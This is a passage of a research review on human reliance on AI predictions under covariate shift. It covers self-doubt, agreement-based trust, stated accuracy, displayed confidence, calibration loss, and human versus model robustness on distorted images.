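The experiment can't show whether people rely on a model more or less out of distribution, because everyone had to write at least ten rules whether or not they trusted the model. Lai and colleagues also warn that Wikipedia and Reddit differ in ways other than their distance from the training data. Crowdworkers may know Reddit's language better than Wikipedia's, and a few slurs were such reliable signs of toxicity in the Reddit data that a simple keyword rule was hard to beat.

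### What differs between the tasks

The change in people's own accuracy is probably the most important difference between the rearrest and profession tasks. People got worse at judging the young defendants and better at judging the short biographies. These changes alone would lower agreement in the first task and raise agreement with right answers in the second, and both changes appear among people who had no advice. Much of the apparent conflict between the tasks may therefore have little to do with reliance.

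The number of possible answers also affects how often people and models agree. In a yes-or-no task, a person and a model that are both wrong always agree. With five professions to choose from, they can be wrong in different ways, so people agree by coincidence less often with a model that makes more mistakes. House-price estimates have no fixed set of answers. These differences make it hard to compare a ten-point fall in agreement on one task with a rise in reliance on another.

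Tasks also differ in whether the model's reasons make sense to people. In the pilot study, students objected when the model treated a drug offence as a sign that a defendant would break the terms of release and a violent offence as a sign that the defendant would comply. Liu and colleagues guess that people accused of serious crimes behave more carefully because they have more to lose. With biographies, the students looked for revealing words such as "surgery" and found the explanations easier to follow. If silly-looking reasons are more common in cases unlike the training data, people who reject predictions because of them could seem to be cautious about unfamiliar cases, even though they are reacting to the reasons instead.

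Finally, participants in the two studies may have differed in what they knew about the shift. Liu and colleagues say that people in Chiang and Yin's experiment were aware of it, whereas their own participants seem to have had no information about it. Reliance was greater among the people who knew, which is the opposite of what we would expect if awareness simply made people careful. But the task and perhaps the measure also differed, so we can't tell from these two studies what effect awareness has. Repeating the ICPSR task could test this if everyone gave a first answer before seeing the model's and only half were told that the model had never been trained on anyone under 25.

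## Why would people defer more on unfamiliar cases?

Someone who disagrees with a model has to judge which of them is more likely to be right, usually without knowing how accurate either is. Suppose a person thinks they are right on 75% of familiar cases and the model on 70%. They will keep their own answer. On unfamiliar cases they feel less sure and put their own accuracy at 60%. If they still credit the model with 70%, they will now follow it, even if its accuracy on those cases has dropped to 55%. (These figures are invented.)

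Reliance rises in this example because the person becomes less confident in themselves but not in the model. Researchers have studied what changes each kind of confidence, but seldom with cases that differed from a model's training data. Most of what follows therefore comes from ordinary settings, and applying it to covariate shift requires a further inference.

### Doubting one's own judgement

A case unlike the training data is often unfamiliar to the person too, and someone who is unsure how to judge it may turn to the model for help.

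In *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves*, Chong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that people's confidence in themselves, rather than their confidence in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (2022) describes the experiment, in which 100 people each solved 30 chess puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and learned how good it was. They then rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI. The AI's accuracy dropped from 80% to 20% during the experiment for some people and rose from 20% to 80% for the others.

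Chong and colleagues also found that people often blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes. This led to a vicious circle in which players lost confidence in their own judgement after following a bad suggestion and became more likely to accept the next one. Something similar could happen to a user who meets a run of unfamiliar cases and blames themselves for the model's failures. However, the experiment changed only the quality of the advice, whereas covariate shift would change the kind of puzzle.

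Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), reports two experiments in which people relied on AI less appropriately when decisions were harder. In one, 34 people identified images while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity, which the researchers used to estimate mental workload. In the other, also described in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024), 200 people read biographies and guessed each person's profession. In this experiment, the researchers counted a decision as hard if participants disagreed about it.

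These experiments count every final answer that matches a wrong recommendation as overreliance, so part of the increase may be coincidence. A hard biography can also be similar to examples in the training data.

People may also use a model to avoid admitting that they don't know. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research chose questions that an AI was likely to get wrong, according to Tom's Guide's *I put ChatGPT to the test*. Without the AI, participants said "I don't know" nearly half the time. With it, most accepted its answer, and they became much more confident but no more accurate. Because the questions were chosen this way, the study doesn't show whether people would have accepted the AI's answers less readily on questions it was good at.

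### Not knowing how hard a case is

Difficulty increases reliance only if people notice it. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, asked 162 students to judge whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right. On easy trials, where many dots moved together, the students were right about 95% of the time. On hard trials they were barely better than guessing. They could press a key to see an algorithm's recommendation, and the researchers told them the algorithm was right 70% of the time on both kinds of trial, which was true.

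The students asked for the recommendation on 8% of easy trials and on 30% to 40% of hard ones. This was sensible, since the algorithm was worse than they were on easy trials and better on hard ones. But they asked too rarely on hard trials, where they were right 67% of the time when they asked and 59% when they didn't. If they had always followed the algorithm on those trials, they would have been right about 70% of the time.

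Students practised on both easy and hard trials in half of the conditions, and on easy trials only in the other half. Those who had practised on hard trials later asked for help on 40% of them, compared with 30% for those who had not. Unfamiliarity therefore made the students rely on the algorithm less. Someone who has never tried a kind of case may not know how badly they will do on it, which could counteract the self-doubt that Chong and colleagues describe.

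Feedback did not clearly correct the problem. Some students received a summary of their own accuracy after each block of trials. Among those who had practised only on easy trials, the summaries reduced requests from 24% of all trials to 15%. Among the others, requests were slightly more frequent with the summaries, but the difference could be due to chance. Liang and colleagues tentatively suggest that the summaries led some students to watch their own improvement instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

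### Good judgement despite low confidence

Low confidence does not always lead people to accept bad advice. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) had 132 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. Each person saw 256 pictures, 192 of them with an AI's classification alongside. The AI was less accurate than people for a third of the participants, about as accurate for another third, and more accurate for the rest.

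All three AIs improved people's accuracy, even the one that was less accurate than they were. The researchers compared the results with a ceiling that counts a picture as correct whenever either the person or the AI would have got it right. People came close to this ceiling, which they could reach only by knowing every time whether to trust their own answer or the AI's. When people felt unsure, the AI also tended to be inaccurate, as might happen on unfamiliar cases. Yet people did far better on those pictures than if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

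Tejeda Lemus and colleagues offer three reasons. People are experts at recognising everyday objects and know how good they are at it. Participants had to state their confidence with every answer, which may have made them think harder. They saw the correct answer after each picture, so they could learn when the AI tended to fail. The display also showed how confident the AI was in each category. Someone who can't name a blurred shape may still see that it isn't a truck and so reject a bad suggestion, but a layperson looking at a defendant's record has no comparable skill.

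The researchers had trained all three AIs on pictures with every level of distortion that participants saw, so this experiment did not test covariate shift. It shows that people can handle advice well when both they and the model find a case hard, but the conditions were unusually favourable.

### Using advice too little

In some experiments, the more common problem is that people ignore good advice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked 1,501 people to check 30 statements each from a database built on Wikipedia. Participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true, and could search the web. The estimates were well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the statements given a probability of 80% were true, and the researchers explained this to participants.

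People were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as if they had always accepted the AI's more likely answer (73.3%). When the AI's estimate was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they had useful knowledge of their own. But when its estimate was below about 33% or above about 69%, they would have done better to follow it every time.

To find out why, the researchers estimated how much weight people gave to each source of evidence. The calculation uses log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), a scale on which independent pieces of evidence can be added:

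log odds of final judgement = b × log odds from the AI + c × log odds from own evidence.

If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources err independently, the correct weights are both 1. The participants' weights were about 0.8 for the AI and 1.6 for their own evidence, so they gave the AI's estimate slightly too little weight and their own evidence far too much. An earlier study of professional radiologists, which shared two researchers with this one, found weights of 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for the radiologists' own evidence. The radiologists weighted their own evidence about right and largely disregarded the AI.

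Both patterns can lead to the same decision. Suppose a person's own evidence suggests a 30% chance that a statement is true, and the AI gives it a 75% chance. With the correct weights, the combined probability is 56%, so the person should call it true. With the amateurs' weights it is 38%, and with the radiologists' weights 39%, so both groups would call it false. If a case had made the amateurs doubt themselves and rely more on the AI, they would have been correcting a mistake.

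Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing people's overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and removing their slight neglect of the AI by only 0.1 points. Participants remained overconfident even though they learned the correct answer after every statement. People in the experiment with distorted photographs got the same kind of feedback, so feedback alone can't explain why they did so well.

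The AI's estimates stayed calibrated throughout the fact-checking experiment, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about unfamiliar cases. But if people start out relying on a model too little, relying on it more in unfamiliar cases may only bring them closer to the right level.

### Trusting a model that agrees with you

Self-doubt can explain why people look for help, but not why they expect a model to provide it. If the model agrees with them on cases they feel sure about, they may assume it will also be right where they are unsure.

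Lu and Yin tested this with predictions about speed dating. Participants read 22 facts about a person and their date, such as their ages and how attractive the person found the date, and predicted whether the person would want to meet again. They answered once before seeing a model's prediction and again afterward. Lu and Yin had already run a pilot study with 315 people to find out which cases people felt confident about.

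In the first experiment, 301 people began with 20 cases of the kind that people felt confident about. The model's predictions matched the usual human answer on all 20 cases for one group, on 70% for another, and on 40% for the third. The model was 70% accurate in every group, so how often it agreed with people didn't indicate how accurate it was. To keep accuracy the same, whenever the researchers made the model disagree with people on a case where people were right, they also made it disagree on a case where people were wrong. Participants received no feedback on accuracy.

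Everyone then judged the same ten cases, of a kind people felt unsure about, and saw the same predictions. People whose model had always agreed with them switched to its answer significantly more often than those whose model had agreed on 40% of cases, by about half a standard deviation. The first group also thought the model more accurate, more competent and easier to understand, and followed it more whether its prediction was right or wrong.

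Trusting a model because it agrees with you can go wrong under covariate shift. Suppose a judge and a model agree on many 40-year-old defendants. The judge comes to trust the model and carries that trust over to a 20-year-old, for whom it is less accurate. Agreement is especially misleading if the model's predictions reflect a mistaken assumption that the judge also holds, because the judge then takes a shared mistake as evidence that the model works.

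In the experiment, however, the model was also 70% accurate on the unsure cases. The researchers had set its predictions by hand, so there was no training data for the cases to differ from. They also did not compare reliance between the confident and unsure cases. The result supports the idea that trust carries over from one kind of case to another. That would explain why people fail to rely on a model less when it gets worse, but for them to rely on it more, something else has to change, such as their confidence in themselves.

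A further experiment by Lu and Yin, with 402 people, complicates the idea. The researchers varied whether people felt confident about the cases on which they agreed with the model, and about the cases on which they disagreed. Disagreeing with the model on cases they felt confident about made people rely on it less only if they had also felt confident about the cases on which they agreed. If they had been unsure about the cases on which they agreed, their confidence about the other cases made no difference to their reliance. The researchers suggest that people look for obvious mistakes, and that a model may seem to reason as they do if it agrees with them on cases they are unsure about. The main analysis left out about a quarter of the participants because the groups would otherwise have differed in how often they agreed with the model.

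People may also trust a model more the longer they use it. In another experiment in Zhang's thesis, 47 people guessed people's professions from 50 biographies with an AI's help. As they went on, they agreed with the AI more, accepted more of its wrong answers and took less time. This happened whether people did all 50 at once or five at a time with breaks of at least an hour. If unfamiliar cases first appear after a model has been in use for a while, its users may have stopped checking its answers by then.

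### One accuracy figure for every case

Developers usually measure a model's accuracy on held-out data, which are examples they set aside before training. The resulting figure may not hold for other cases, even though it seems a better guide than agreement. A judge who knew only the court model's accuracy on older defendants would expect too much of it for a 20-year-old.

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach tested how laypeople respond to such figures in large randomised experiments. Both the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed affected their trust, including how often they changed their answers to match the model's. The effect of the stated accuracy could also depend on the observed accuracy. So people don't simply accept a stated figure once they have evidence of their own, which someone who never learns the outcomes lacks.

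The second speed-dating experiment comes closer to showing what happens when people apply an accuracy figure to the wrong cases. Lu and Yin again started their 466 participants on 20 cases that people felt confident about. They then told some participants that the model had been 50% accurate on those cases, and others that it had been 80% accurate. Finally, everyone received the same predictions on the same ten cases that people felt unsure about.

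People who had seen the higher figure relied on the model more, by about a third of a standard deviation in the switch fraction, even though everyone was now getting the same advice. They had applied a figure from one set of cases to another, where it no longer distinguished a better model from a worse one. People can easily make the same mistake with a held-out accuracy figure under covariate shift. The participants weren't careless, since nobody had told them that the figure might not apply to the new cases.

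Once people knew the model's accuracy, how often it had agreed with them no longer significantly affected their reliance on it overall. People with the 80% model relied on it slightly less when it had agreed with them more, though this difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people who often disagreed with a model and then learned it was very accurate may have begun to doubt their own ability.

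People may have other expectations about where a model will fail. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) proposes that people judge an AI by the features of a task that affect human performance. For example, someone who finds a sum difficult may expect an AI to be more likely to get it wrong. This would make people rely less on a model for cases that look hard, but it would not protect them when an unfamiliar case looks ordinary, as a 20-year-old defendant does to a judge.

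### The model's displayed confidence

Many models give a confidence score with each prediction. Unlike a single accuracy figure, this score could drop when a case is unfamiliar, but it can also stay high while the model's accuracy falls. People who trust the score would then have a reason to follow the model in cases where they shouldn't.

*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) reports a new experiment with distorted photographs. The 135 participants classified each picture alone, answered again after seeing an AI's advice, and then learned the correct answer. About half saw the AI's confidence in each category as shades of green, and the others saw only its top choice. There were again three AIs of different quality. The researchers had trained the two better ones on distorted pictures. The worst had been trained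 only on ordinary photographs, so the distorted pictures were in effect out of distribution for it.

With the worst AI, displaying confidence raised people's odds of changing an answer by 56% and lowered their odds of a correct final answer by 23%. For example, if people had been right 60% of the time without the display, they would have been right about 54% of the time with it. With the best AI, the display led people to change their answers less and be right slightly more often.

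This is some of the most direct evidence that displayed confidence can do harm under a shift. The worst AI's confidence also matched its accuracy least well. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues think this may have misled people, but note that they can't separate it from the effect of the AI's low accuracy. The display also showed the AI's second and third choices, so some people may have switched to one of those. The comparison for the worst AI was between separate groups of 23 and 24 people, so differences between the groups may account for part of the effect.

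A model's confidence can also affect how confident people feel. In a randomised experiment reported in *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence an AI displayed, which changed how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The effect was weaker when people learned straight away whether their decisions were correct. Someone with a justified doubt about an unfamiliar case could lose it on seeing a confident prediction.

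People may also check a case less closely when an AI is confident. In the fact-checking experiment, participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI rated it as 50% likely to be true. If the AI is well calibrated, this saves effort and does little harm, and Agarwal and colleagues found that it made people's own evidence only slightly less accurate. But if the AI gives wrong answers with high confidence, people would spend less effort on the cases that most need checking.

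### Learning to correct a model's confidence

If people can learn that a model is overconfident, they might allow for it. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people and an invented AI. On each of 50 trials, people watched coloured dots for a second and saw which colour the AI had chosen as the most numerous and how confident it was. They then judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful information.

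The AI was right half the time in all four groups, but the relationship between its confidence and its accuracy differed between them. In the overconfident version, the best strategy was to believe the AI only when it displayed more than about 75% confidence. In the reversed version, the AI was more likely to be wrong when it displayed higher confidence.

| Correct judgements about the AI (%) | Trials 1–10 | Trials 41–50 |
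|---|---|---|
| Standard confidence | 62 | 86 |
| Overconfident | 55 | 87 |
| Underconfident | 62 | 88 |
| Reversed | 42 | 69 |

People learned to correct for both overconfidence and underconfidence. Those with the overconfident AI believed 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. Reversed confidence was much harder to correct for. In that group, 44% of people were still right no more than 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups.

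Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If c is the AI's displayed confidence and v is the person's belief that the AI is right, then

log(v/(1 − v)) = b + w × log(c/(1 − c)).

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. On average, people began with a b of 0.60 and a w of 0.69, so when the AI displayed 50% confidence, they believed it had about a 65% chance of being right. After each trial, b and w change in proportion to how wrong the person's belief was.

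Suppose the AI displays 90% confidence. A person with the average starting values thinks there is an 89% chance that it is right. If it turns out to be wrong and the learning rate for both b and w is 0.2 (a value chosen for illustration), b falls to 0.42 and w to 0.30. The next time the AI displays 90% confidence, the person thinks there is only a 75% chance that it is right. A few confident mistakes can change people's trust a good deal, provided people find out about the mistakes.

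A judge may find out whether a prediction was right only after months, or never. Covariate shift also makes it harder to learn what the AI's confidence means. In the experiment, the relation between the AI's confidence and its accuracy stayed the same for all 50 trials. Under a shift, people who had learned what 90% confidence meant for familiar cases would have to learn it again for unfamiliar ones. If the two kinds of cases were mixed, people would also have to tell which was which.

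### Telling the causes apart

The experiments on chess, speed dating, fact-checking and moving dots did not compare cases inside a model's training distribution with cases outside it. They show that self-doubt, agreement, accuracy figures and displayed confidence can each change reliance, but they do not show that any of these factors produced the result in *You'd Better Stop!*, which did involve a shift. Liu and colleagues also tested a real shift, but they did not measure people's confidence in each answer, so they could not check whether self-doubt played a part.

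In the 2023 experiment with distorted photographs, Tejeda Lemus and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often as the pictures became more distorted, and they describe this as a general pattern rather than one confined to a single AI. If the pattern holds for the two of the three AIs that had been trained on distorted pictures, it can't be a response to cases the AI had never seen. The difficulty of the pictures for people would be enough to explain it. People would then rely more on any model when they found a case hard, and unfamiliar cases would be dangerous only because the model happened to be worse on them too.

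This hint is weak because the researchers counted every change of answer. As pictures get more distorted, people's first answers are wrong more often, so they disagree with the AI more often and have more chances to switch. A stronger test would use the switch fraction and compare an AI trained on distorted pictures with one trained only on clear ones. Half of the participants could practise on distorted pictures beforehand. If self-doubt is the main cause, people should switch more often on distorted pictures with either AI when its confidence is hidden, and practice should change the size of that increase. If displayed confidence is the main cause, the increase should appear only when people can see the AI's confidence, and its size should depend on which AI they have.

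## Do people hold up better than models on unfamiliar inputs?

Whether it makes sense to rely on a model more in unfamiliar cases depends on how much worse the model and the person each get. People held up better than the model in all three of Liu and colleagues' tasks, but the models were simple and the data splits were chosen to make them do badly. Other researchers have measured how much performance thousands of models lose on unfamiliar inputs and, for images, have compared those losses with people's.

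### How much accuracy models lose

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to large neural networks. They tested each model on new examples from its training distribution and on examples from a different one, such as satellite images from later years or wildlife photographs from cameras in new places. For most of these shifts, a model's accuracy on the familiar distribution was almost enough to predict its accuracy on the other. Among 219 models trained on the photograph collection ImageNet and tested on a later imitation of it, a straight line relating the two accuracies accounted for 99.6% of the variation.

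The line is straightest on the probit scale. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy out of distribution) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy in distribution) + b.

Each shift has its own a and b. One of Miller and colleagues' simulations has a slope of 0.7 and no intercept, which gives these figures:

| Accuracy in distribution (%) | Accuracy out of distribution (%) | Mistakes, out of distribution compared with in |
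|---|---|---|
| 80 | 72.2 | 1.4 times as many |
| 90 | 81.5 | 1.9 times as many |
| 95 | 87.5 | 2.5 times as many |

The model that was more accurate before the shift is still more accurate after it, but its error rate grows by a larger factor. Someone who hears that a model is 95% accurate expects one mistake in twenty, but after the shift the model makes one in eight.

The simulation also suggests where such a line could come from. Picture two kinds of case as two round clouds of points, with a model drawing a boundary between them. Its accuracy is Φ(d/σ), where d is the distance from the centre of a cloud to the boundary and σ is the spread of the cloud. If a shift pulls the clouds together, so that every d shrinks to 0.7 of its former size, accuracy becomes Φ(0.7 × d/σ) wherever the boundary was. All the models then lie on one line with a slope of 0.7. (Pulling the clouds together also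 changes P(y|x) a little, so this isn't pure covariate shift.)

Sometimes a model's accuracy on familiar inputs doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Miller and colleagues trained networks to find tumours in tissue slides and tested them on slides from another hospital, which stained and scanned its samples differently. Networks that were 95% accurate on slides from the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from the new one.

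A strong overall correlation between models' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar inputs can also hide the opposite pattern in most of the unfamiliar inputs. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections to tell normal images from abnormal ones, and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Over the whole test set, the correlation between accuracy on the four familiar collections and accuracy on the fifth was 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 test images, about 77% of the total, it was −0.60, so the models that did better on familiar X-rays tended to do worse on that subset.

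It may seem impossible for a relation to hold on average and fail on most of the images. Suppose that model A is better than model B on familiar X-rays, and that both then read 100 new ones. On 75 of them, A gets 57 right and B gets 60. On the other 25, A gets 20 right and B only 10. A wins overall by 77 to 70, although B is the better model for three-quarters of the images. (These figures are invented.)

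Salaudeen and colleagues found the subset by searching for the images that would make the correlation as low as possible. Such a search can find a pattern that arose by chance, so they checked the result on models they hadn't used in the search. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation, and the correlation was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so the difficulty of the images doesn't explain the result. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including disorders of the lining of the lungs. The size of such subsets varied a lot, and in a set of drawings and photographs, only about 6% of the images showed the reversal.

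The researchers blame spurious cues, which are features that accompany the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. A model that relies on daylight to recognise an animal will do well until it gets infrared pictures. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make models that are more accurate on familiar data less accurate on unfamiliar data. A hospital that picks a model for its accuracy on familiar X-rays could therefore choose the worse one for most of its own patients, though the correlation alone doesn't show how much worse.

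### Does confidence fall along with accuracy?

A classifier can be extremely confident about inputs that are nothing like its training data.

The reason is much the same as for the straight line that missed y = x² so badly at x = 2. Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A network of such units is made up of flat pieces joined at creases. Starting from the training data and moving away in one direction, an input eventually crosses the last crease. From there on, the score for each possible answer follows a straight line. Unless the top two lines are parallel, the gap between them keeps growing. With two possible answers, the usual formula for confidence is

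confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)).

A gap of 2 between the two classes' scores gives 88% confidence, a gap of 5 gives 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. The gap grows as an input moves away from the training data, so distance alone pushes the confidence towards 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in almost every direction.

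The result concerns inputs that can be arbitrarily far from the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that a model's confidence on images can't become arbitrarily high, because pixel brightness is limited. Designers can also change the network to prevent such confidence. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class whose score exceeds all the others far from the training data.

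High confidence is sometimes justified even on inputs far from the training data. A model that tells adults from children by height should be more confident that someone two metres tall is an adult than that someone 1.6 metres tall is, even if nobody in its training data was taller than 1.8 metres.

Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, worked out exactly when calibration survives covariate shift. Take all the inputs to which a model gives the same confidence s, and average the true probability of the answer, P(y|x), over them. Calibration is unchanged if, at every level of s, this average is the same for the new inputs as for the training inputs:

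E_train[P(y|x) | s] = E_use[P(y|x) | s].

Suppose a model displays 80% confidence on two kinds of case that are equally common in its training data. It is right on 90% of one kind and 70% of the other, so it is right 80% of the time overall. If the harder kind later makes up three-quarters of these cases, the model will be right only 75% of the time when it displays 80%. If it were right on 80% of each kind, changing the mix would not affect its accuracy. For a kind of case that was absent from training, such as defendants under 25, nobody has checked how often the model is right when it displays 80%.

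Dong and colleagues also measured the loss of calibration on real images by training networks on handwritten digits and testing them on photographs of house numbers. They used expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides all the scores by one constant, which they set using familiar data.

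| Calibration error on house numbers (percentage points) | No correction | Temperature scaling | Dong and colleagues' method | Correction using labelled house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| ResNet20 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 36.8 | 0.5 |
| DenseNet40 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 38.4 | 0.9 |

A network can hardly reach an error of 81 points unless it is nearly certain of almost every answer and wrong about most of them. The standard correction barely helped. Dong and colleagues' method did better, but it requires some of the new images in advance, though not their correct answers. These are small networks facing a drastic change, but the uncorrected error was still between 9 and 23 points when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits from another collection.

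For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner. Models that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad range of images, were consistently better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch. A further test suggested that this was due to the earlier training rather than the size of the network.

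Roschewitz and colleagues also found a simple way to improve the calibration of single models under shift. When they tuned the confidence correction, they added some photographs of textures unrelated to the task, about a tenth as many as the ordinary images. This often made calibration worse on familiar cases. A user might then get more accurate confidence scores for a strange X-ray but less accurate ones for ordinary X-rays, which may be far more numerous.

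A model's accuracy can fall on unfamiliar inputs without a matching fall in its confidence. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work in which calibration got worse under distribution shift even where models kept part of their accuracy. Since people tend to follow confident predictions, a modest loss of accuracy can do disproportionate harm.

### People and models on the same altered pictures

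Early studies found that people recognized distorted pictures far better than models did, but most of that lead had gone by 2021. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on the same 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with noise or low contrast. The people gave 85,120 answers, sorting the pictures into 16 categories such as chair, dog and airplane.

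Models did better than people on 12 of the 17 sets. People did better on sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred pictures, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The amount of training data affected a model's performance the most. However, people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. Geirhos and colleagues kept the viewing time short to make the comparison fair to networks that process an image in a single pass, and they say people might do better with more time.

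By then the pictures may also no longer have been unfamiliar to the models, because the web is full of blurred and grainy photographs and a model trained on hundreds of millions of web images has probably seen many of them. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions for *LAION-C* that would be rare even on the web. They rebuilt photographs as mosaics of other pictures, redrew them in bent vertical lines, shifted strips sideways, changed the brightness in a chequerboard pattern, or covered them with shapes or with small patches of other images. The right answer for each photograph stayed the same, so they describe the change as covariate shift.

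Nineteen students each sorted 600 distorted pictures into 16 categories, with two and a half seconds to view each picture and a bonus for high scores. Guessing would score about 6%. The table compares their scores with those of the best model overall, a very large network called EVA, and a version of ResNet-50, a smaller standard network trained only on ImageNet.

| Accuracy (%) | Average person | Best person on each distortion | EVA | ResNet-50 |
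|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 18.8 |
| Shifted strips | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 20.8 |
| Chequerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 23.4 |
| Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 21.2 |
| Patches | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 7.0 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 19.9 |

Whether people hold up better than models therefore depends on the model. The average person scored 27 points higher than ResNet-50 overall, and higher on every distortion, but 20 points lower than EVA overall. The gap between the two networks is much smaller on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where ResNet-50 scores 81% and EVA 90% with a thousand categories to choose from. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, scored 54% on a sample of the distorted pictures, about level with the best people, and current models may well do better.

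EVA's lead comes from three of the six distortions. It was no better than the average person on mosaics and shifted strips. Li and colleagues suspect that models recognise heavily covered objects partly from the background, since the patches hide about 92% of the object at the highest level. The background helps only when objects appear in their usual surroundings.

People and models also get different pictures wrong. Li and colleagues measured the overlap on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 means mistakes on exactly the same pictures, and no model scored much above 0.4. A person and a model working together could therefore do better than either alone.

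### Unfamiliar to the model or to the person

All of these studies chose distortions because they were unlike a model's training data. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, point out that this criterion means little for a person, who has no fixed set of training examples. They reused Geirhos and colleagues' pictures but ranked the distortions by how much they worsened people's performance.

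To compute their score, they convert each person's accuracy to log odds, subtract the average for undistorted pictures from the average for distorted ones, and divide the difference by the standard deviation for undistorted ones. On undistorted pictures, the average was 2.14 (about 89% accuracy) and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that cut people's accuracy to 80% would score about −2.7, and one that cut it to 50% would score −7.6. The pictures fell into four groups by score, from those that gave people almost no trouble to those on which they could only guess.

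Measured this way, people's accuracy varied less across kinds of distortion than the accuracy of the 31 models did. Two people also got the same pictures wrong more often than a person and almost any model did, so one person's mistakes are a better guide to another person's than to a model's.

The score measures difficulty, which isn't quite the same as unfamiliarity. A foggy road is hard to read even for someone who drives it every day. But the score does separate a distortion's effect on people from its effect on models, which matters for deciding whom to trust, because an input can be unfamiliar to one but not the other.

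Some inputs that are unfamiliar to a model are ordinary to a person. Xu and colleagues found no clear change in people's accuracy when a photograph was turned on its side or replaced with a sketch, though only four people saw each kind of distortion and the test for a difference was strict. Geirhos and colleagues found that the same rotation halved some networks' accuracy. Models can do worse even on a careful imitation of a familiar test set. Miller and colleagues note that models score lower on newer versions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, while people do about equally well on the old and new versions.

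In such cases the person should usually get more weight than before, but how much more depends on how accurate the person was to begin with. People have practised recognising objects all their lives, but a judge who has seen hundreds of 20-year-olds may still be poor at predicting which of them will come back to court. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, laypeople did no better than the model on young defendants.

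Pictures that look strange to a person can be familiar to a model trained on similar ones. Li and colleagues took a large network that scored 51% on the vertical-line pictures and trained it further on other photographs with the six distortions. Its accuracy on the vertical-line pictures rose to 94%, while the best person, who had never practised on them, scored 55%. Someone who finds these pictures baffling is right to rely on this network more than usual.

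Before that extra training, the vertical-line pictures were new to both the network and the students, and the network's 51% was close to the best person's 55%. When pictures are new to both sides, that alone gives no reason to favour either. EVA was far ahead of people on the chequerboard pictures and slightly behind on the mosaics, though both kinds were new. The model's accuracy on familiar pictures is a weak guide to which will do better, and its confidence may be a worse one. Without some test of both people and the model on the new kind of picture, a user has little basis for choosing between them.

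## When is it right to defer more on an unfamiliar case?

Suppose researchers had tested both the judge and the model on 20-year-old defendants, so that both accuracies were known. If the two then disagreed about a defendant, the judge could decide whether to defer (take the model's answer) by comparing how likely each is to be right when they disagree.

### The rule for a yes-or-no question

Let a be the probability that the model is right and c the probability that the person is right, and suppose their errors are independent. On a yes-or-no question they can disagree in only two ways. The model is right and the person wrong with probability a(1 − c), and the reverse happens with probability (1 − a)c. Therefore

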